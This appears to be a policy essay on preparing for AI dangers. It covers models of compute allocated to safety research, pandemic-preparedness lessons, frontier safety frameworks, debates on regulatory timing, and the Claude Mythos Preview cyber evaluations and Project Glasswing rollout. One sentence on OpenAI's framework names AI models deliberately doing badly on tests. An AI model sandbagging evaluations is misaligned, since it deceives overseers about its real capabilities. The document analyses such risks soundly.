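Under Gan's policy of learning first, the developer puts all its computing into safety research for 12 months, then follows its original path a year late. Its computing has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and safety research gets the rest.

This policy works if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. At 69%, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. The 75% figure for full speed assumes productivity equal to the fitted value, at which this policy would leave only a 2% chance. Gan's results don't show whether another policy could provide both guarantees when productivity is between 57% and 69% of the fitted value.

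The policy reduces the value of the services customers receive over five years by 13%. The loss looks small because the services would be worth far more in the later years. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, which few companies could survive without outside money. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value, another version of the policy lowers the loss to 4.1%, but it leaves a risk of 8% instead of 2%. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be very valuable.

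### When later research is better

Safety researchers might achieve more by waiting for stronger models, which they could study and use to help with the work. Findings from early models may also be out of date by the time dangerous models arrive. But waiting leaves the developer less protected, and pausing late in the period is dangerous because it means running a more dangerous model.

Gan compares different starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its capability research computing to safety.

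| Productivity of safety research by the end of the period | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

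The case for waiting is weak unless both stronger models make research much more productive and early knowledge fades. Even then, waiting for the best month gains only about 3 percentage points. A developer that planned to wait could also miss the right time, since three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months.

### Safety work without delay

Gan's paper on the allocation of computing uses the same scenario but sets a budget for how much customers can lose. In the main case, customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services during the 18 months, and the developer delays nothing. Raising safety's share of computing from 5% to a constant 14.8% lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Using the same budget mostly at the start lowers it to 51%. In that plan, the developer begins with more than a third of its computing in safety and returns to 5% by the time it is halfway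 to the final capability.

Early safety work protects against more of the danger still to come. It also takes less value away from customers, because at the start the developer has less computing to offer them and its models are less useful. If early knowledge stays useful, the productivity of safety research would have to more than triple over the period for safety's share of computing to rise relative to the customers' share.

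The 51% is much higher than the 8% in the paper on ceilings because customers give up far less. Even at this level of spending, more than half of the original risk remains. Tripling the budget to 34.5% lowers the risk to 36%.

Gan also asks whether the extra computing should come from customers or from capability research. Customers lose less by giving up computing themselves if the developer can give them most of its computing once capability research is finished. If it can't, they lose less when the developer slows capability research instead. They also lose less that way if capability research already takes more than 64% of the developer's computing, and Anthropic's accounts suggest that it may.

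### How much rests on the judgments

Gan describes the numbers as consequences of the AI Futures Project's judgments, not as estimates. Other people put the danger much lower. If the risk at full speed is 25%, and a pause would cut it in the same proportion, the front-loaded plan lowers it to 14%, and the advice on dividing the computing stays the same.

The judgment about the pause matters more for the two promises. If a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to only 60%, instead of 40%, Gan's formulas, refitted to that judgment, imply that the developer would need almost 32 months to get the final model under the same ceiling. It has only 30, so no rule could keep both promises. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI, so it is hard to say which judgment is better.

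### What each model treats as unknown

| Model | Unknown | Known |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | The size of the risk and the effect of spending, in the simulations | The danger kills everyone, once, on a set date |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Whether and when a disaster will come | How much damage it would do in each industry |
| Gans | Whether AI is harmful | How much harm it would do |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Whether the technology is good or bad, and what the company will learn | What each level of the technology is worth in either case |
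| Gan, in both papers | How productive safety research is, and in some cases how long its results stay useful | How dangerous each level of capability is |

None of these models includes uncertainty about the form of the danger, but such uncertainty would affect their results in different ways. In Jones's model, it would lower the share of the risk that spending can remove. Suppose the total risk is 10% and the corrected calculation gives optimal spending of 15.8% of GDP. If money can buy only specific defences, and half of the removable risk comes from dangers that nobody has identified, optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP. The total risk is still 10%, but spending can remove less of it.

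Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily banning the technology in the industries where it could do the most harm. A regulator would have to rank industries by potential harm, which it may not be able to do if it doesn't know what form the harm will take. It could still slow adoption in every industry with a single tax, but this wouldn't delay adoption longest in the most dangerous industries.

Regulators can set the speed limit with less knowledge of what form the harm will take. The limit works against any harm that grows with the technology's scale, as long as the regulator can judge how likely and how bad the harm might be. It does little about a danger that is already serious at a small scale, such as a model that helps one person make a pathogen.

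The form of the payoff affects Gan's results mainly through the assumption that safety knowledge carries over to later models. In the main scenario, all safety research is general preparation because it reduces every later hazard by the same proportion. If half of the knowledge stops being useful as models advance, the learn-first policy can keep both promises only if productivity is above the fitted value. In the extreme case, a developer slows down to study the wrong problem and learns nothing useful. Gan finds that a proposed rule reserving minimum shares of computing for customers and safety research would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer would spend longer running dangerous models without making them safer.

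## Preparing for dangers that cannot be named in advance

Health officials expect another pandemic but do not know which virus will cause it. They had spent years preparing for a pandemic from an unknown virus when COVID-19 arrived, so the response to COVID-19 shows which kinds of preparation helped.

### What earlier coronavirus research bought

A vaccine platform is a method of making vaccines that developers can reuse for different diseases. An mRNA vaccine, for example, carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. To make a vaccine against a new virus, developers mostly need to change the instructions, so the platform helps prepare for viruses that are not yet known.

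Developers still have to know which piece of the virus to use, and for COVID-19 that knowledge came from more specific research. After outbreaks of two other coronaviruses, SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, scientists studied the spike protein that these viruses use to enter cells. The spike changes shape easily, which makes it a difficult target. By 2017 researchers had found two small alterations that keep the MERS spike in one shape, and the same alterations worked on the spike of the virus that causes COVID-19.

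Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest to be developed, had taken about four years.

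Hussain Lalani and colleagues found that the US government spent at least $31.9 billion on mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, with only $337 million of it, about 1%, spent before the pandemic. Most of the rest paid for doses, many of which the government ordered before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Without those orders, the early research would have saved far fewer lives. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented between 14 million and 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

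The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and charities set up in 2017 to fund vaccines, now wants to cut the 326 days to 100. Its 100 Days Mission depends on doing as much of the work as possible before an outbreak. In prototype-pathogen research, scientists choose a representative virus from each of the roughly 25 families known to infect people, find out which part of it a vaccine should target, and take a vaccine through early trials. If another virus from the same family then starts a pandemic, developers can adapt that vaccine, though it may not help against viruses from other families.

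Dimitrios Gouglas and colleagues estimated in 2018 that getting a vaccine through early trials for each of 11 epidemic diseases would cost at least $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion. At the upper figure, 25 families would cost about $8.4 billion. The International Monetary Fund expected COVID-19 to cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. If there is a 20% chance of a similar pandemic while the research is still useful, the programme would pay for itself if it reduced the loss by 0.3%. But nobody can be sure that a prototype will help, since HIV has been known for four decades and still has no vaccine.

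### Where general preparation failed

British officials labelled their plans as preparation for pandemics in general, but the plans were mainly for influenza and much of the detail suited no other disease. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In 2019 an international index of health security had ranked the United States first and Britain second for preparedness, and both then had very high death rates from Covid-19.

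Platforms can also fail in ways nobody expects. Before the pandemic, CEPI had funded three of them, at the University of Queensland, Imperial College London and the company CureVac, and none produced an authorised COVID-19 vaccine. The Queensland vaccine used a fragment of an HIV protein to hold the spike protein in place. In 2020 some trial volunteers falsely tested positive for HIV, so the university abandoned the vaccine. CEPI's funding for a MERS vaccine project at Oxford University proved more useful, because the team reused its method for COVID-19. A funder who had backed only one platform could easily have ended up with no vaccine.

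Reserve capacity may not work when people need it. The American government had paid Emergent BioSolutions since 2012 to keep a factory ready for emergencies. In 2021, workers there contaminated enough of a COVID-19 vaccine to make up to 15 million doses. Poorer countries also had to wait for vaccines. COVAX, an international programme for sharing them, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but passed 1 billion only in January 2022.

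General preparation is also hard to keep funding, because in most years it produces no visible results. In August 2025, less than five years after the first mRNA vaccines, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth almost $500 million.

### Safeguards tied to a list

AI developers have mostly prepared by listing dangerous abilities. Under an if-then framework, a developer names an ability, sets a level at which it would become a serious threat, and commits to certain safeguards if a model reaches that level.

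OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks models' ability to make biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and improve AI itself. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level needs them during development. Google DeepMind's framework covers similar risks, and its September 2025 version added harmful manipulation. The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks all developers should do.

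Under these frameworks, the developer promises specific preparations but mostly pays for them only if the danger arrives. This avoids waste, but it works only if the danger is on the list, a test detects it in time, and the safeguards are ready when the model is. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking an ability is that the risk can be measured, which excludes any danger that nobody has identified. OpenAI also keeps a second list, without fixed thresholds, of abilities that need more research, such as deliberately doing badly on tests.

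Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits AI developers' safety frameworks with clear triggers and firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But the frameworks treat each danger separately and concentrate on prevention. For example, they have no trigger for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. Other organisations also cannot tell from them what a developer would do in a crisis.

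Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans saying what they would do in each scenario, what would make them act, and what resources they had set aside. An official could then discover before a crisis that two plans conflict, or that everyone expects somebody else to act. Health and nuclear agencies already have some arrangements of this kind, including rules about when governments must report an outbreak and a shared scale for classifying nuclear accidents. Mengesha argues that AI agencies can't build theirs gradually through experience, as those agencies did, because the first serious accident might be too severe.

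A registry still starts from scenarios that somebody has imagined. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) partly addresses this limitation by choosing scenarios for their variety instead of their likelihood, then identifying what a government would need to be able to do in each. The 40 most likely scenarios might all be similar, but if tracing the source of an attack would help in 30 of 40 very different ones, it will probably help in some that nobody wrote down.

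### Deferring what nobody can foresee

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept that developers must prepare for some risks before there is clear evidence of the AI abilities that would cause them. They prioritize risks where they can foresee how those abilities might arise, and leave more speculative ones to later research. They also assume that AI will improve fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing and research, without large unexplained jumps.

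Suppose early research on one speculative danger costs 2 and would prevent 100 of harm if the danger were real. Research that began only after the first evidence appeared would cost the same and prevent 60. If the danger has a 1% chance of being real, early research loses 1 on average, while deferring it gains about 0.6. Deferring is better if the chance is below about 5%.

However, this assumes that somebody will notice the evidence. If the first clear sign of the danger is the catastrophe itself, later research cannot prevent it, and early research is worth its cost at any chance above 2%. So deferral makes sense for dangers that are likely to start small, provided the developer pays people to look for them. Dangers are more likely to start small if progress is fairly smooth, though individual abilities can still appear suddenly.

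### Two ways to keep the option to regulate

Governments face the same choice with laws. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) applies real options theory to regulation. A government that doesn't legislate today can still do so later, when it knows more, so passing a law now has to be worth more than keeping the option to decide later. Rinehart adds that waiting doesn't leave AI unregulated, since American agencies already have consumer protection and product recall powers, and more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents bear on AI.

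In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI also oppose strict rules now. They point out that early regulators often misjudge what is coming. A 1992 American law on home audio recording was soon mostly obsolete because people began using personal computers. A 2024 Californian bill would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

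The disagreement is about whether governments must prepare in advance to be able to regulate later. Winter and Bullock argue that they must, because recruiting specialists, arranging secure tests and setting up channels for confidential information take years. They want governments to start on all of these, require reports from developers, protect employees who reveal dangers, and help companies prevent the theft of their models. They estimate that one reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

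Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government will need to regulate a new danger from AI. Well-prepared rules would prevent 100 units of harm, and rushed ones would prevent 40. If building the capacity to prepare rules well costs the equivalent of 5 units, the expected net benefit of building it beforehand is 0.2 × (100 − 40) − 5 = 7 units. Building it would still be worth the cost if the chance were only 9%.

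Critics could reply that a government with the staff and powers to regulate is more likely to regulate unnecessarily. Bullock (2026) compares this to giving the government a hammer and hoping that it won't imagine nails, and concedes that nobody can rule out the risk. If needless regulation would cause a loss of 60, the gain of 7 disappears once the new capacity makes such regulation about 15 percentage points more likely when there is no danger. This risk is a good reason to begin with expertise and information, which are harder to misuse than powers to ban things. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers off their list for a similar reason.

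Their claim that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount is much weaker. They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost, because AI could be the most important invention in history. But the size of the benefit matters too, and a policy aimed at an enormous danger may hardly reduce it. In the example, the capacity is worth at most 12.

Rinehart writes that for existential risks, detection is more important than prevention. Detection depends on having people who can test models and on requiring companies to report what they find, and these make up much of what Winter and Bullock want to fund. The two positions conflict more clearly over whether to forbid regulation. In 2025 Congress considered stopping American states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and the Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed it because it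 would have removed options without replacing them, and by Rinehart's own reasoning, a ten-year ban also gives up an option.

Neither essay explains how a government would know when to regulate. Adner and Levinthal pointed out a similar problem for firms, which have difficulty knowing when to stop exploring a new technology. An official who waits for proof of a danger may always find a reason to wait longer.

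### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this. The skills came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, and the same improvements made the model better at repairing software.

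They measured the change by asking models to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. One test used already-fixed flaws in part of the Firefox browser. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and partly succeeded 29 more times. Another test graded the worst failure a model could cause in a program on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs.

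According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. It was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

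### Access in stages

Anthropic gave the model first to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it moved to three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

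Restricting access gave defenders a head start of uncertain length. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon showed similar cyber skills, and Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group got into Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's suppliers. It also points out that early access suits cyber dangers unusually well, because defenders can use the same skills as attackers to find flaws, and then repair them. Giving vaccine makers early access to a model that could design a dangerous virus might help them, but they would still need months to test a vaccine and produce enough doses.

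### More flaws than anyone could repair

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). In about a month, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The developers of Firefox found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, over ten times as many as they had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

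Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Outside security firms checked most of the first 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious. Of those checked, about 91% were real flaws and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the code, often volunteers, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

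The table shows how the work on open-source software has gone since May. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard, and the May figures from an earlier version of it. The figures include flaws of every severity.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
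| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

At the average rate since May, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws already reported to them. That is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic doesn't learn about every patch and maintainers will decide that some flaws aren't worth fixing. But reports are arriving about seven times as fast as known patches.

The security company VulnCheck has been much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats that figure. The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, whereas the dashboard's 629 includes every patch Anthropic knows of. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders also can't see what companies such as Microsoft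 find and repair in their own products. The public figures therefore cover only the open-source part of the project, where repairs are probably slowest.

VulnCheck's evidence on quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe security flaws, confirmed 6 as minor flaws and had yet to assess 9. Anthropic's 94% accuracy figure comes from the firms it hired to check the findings. Those firms count a flaw as real even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it.

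VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Just Security puts the usual share at 5% to 6%, which would be about 24. The number could be low because the flaws weren't very useful to attackers or because defenders repaired them first. It doesn't include any flaws that attackers found themselves.

### What was ready and what Anthropic improvised

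Several useful practices were in place before April. The AI Security Institute had been testing models' cyber skills since 2023 and had made its tests harder as models improved, so it could quickly confirm that the new model was more capable than earlier ones. The software industry had a long-standing convention of giving maintainers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* adapts such practices to flaws found by AI, and the company was already following its principles when it announced the model.

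Even staged access had been considered before. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy set no threshold for cyber skills, but it listed them as needing investigation and suggested tiered access or a gradual release for models that were very good at them. So the company had thought of the right measure but hadn't settled when it would apply or who would get access.

Anthropic improvised most of the rest. It had to choose partners, hire security firms to check its findings, and build a public record of those findings. It had no safeguards strong enough for a general release, and wrote in May that no other company did either. In April it had professional reviewers check serious flaws before it reported them, but warned that it might eventually have to relax this rule. By November, 63% of its reports had gone to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had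 asked for unchecked findings. In October it launched a free scanning service that open-source projects can opt into. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

The money also went mostly to finding flaws, which turned out to be cheap. A thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen possible flaws, including one that was 27 years old. Repairs were the bottleneck, yet Anthropic offered $25 in credits for every $1 it gave to open-source groups. Credits were more useful to large companies, which employ engineers to fix their own code. Businesses using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

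### A surprise of kind, timing or size

This kind of danger was already known. OpenAI's framework had covered cyberattacks since 2023, and in 2025 Anthropic had reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using one of its models against about 30 organisations. At most, the balance between two known skills was unexpected, because a month before the announcement Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

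The timing was a moderate surprise. Forecasters expected models to reach this level, but Mythos Preview beat even the AI Security Institute's revised trend.

The size of the jump was the largest surprise, although all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the Firefox result. Suppose each model made 400 attempts and every exploit took ten independent steps. The success rate would then have risen from 0.5% to 45% overall, but only from about 59% to 92% on each step. The difference was also smaller in the institute's simulated attack, where partial progress counts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

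In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic has released too little detail for anyone to check. The Firefox developers' experience suggests that it is better, though they may also have searched harder the second time. Schneier's objection doesn't apply to writing exploits, where there is better evidence of a large jump in ability.

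A longer or better list of dangers would therefore have helped very little, since the existing one already included cyberattacks. Anthropic could have prepared for the size of the jump by deciding beforehand who would get early access and by hiring reviewers sooner. It was already clear before Mythos Preview that the volunteers who maintain open-source code were short of time. Governments and software companies could have paid more people to do that work, which would have been useful whether this model, a rival's or a human researcher found the flaws.
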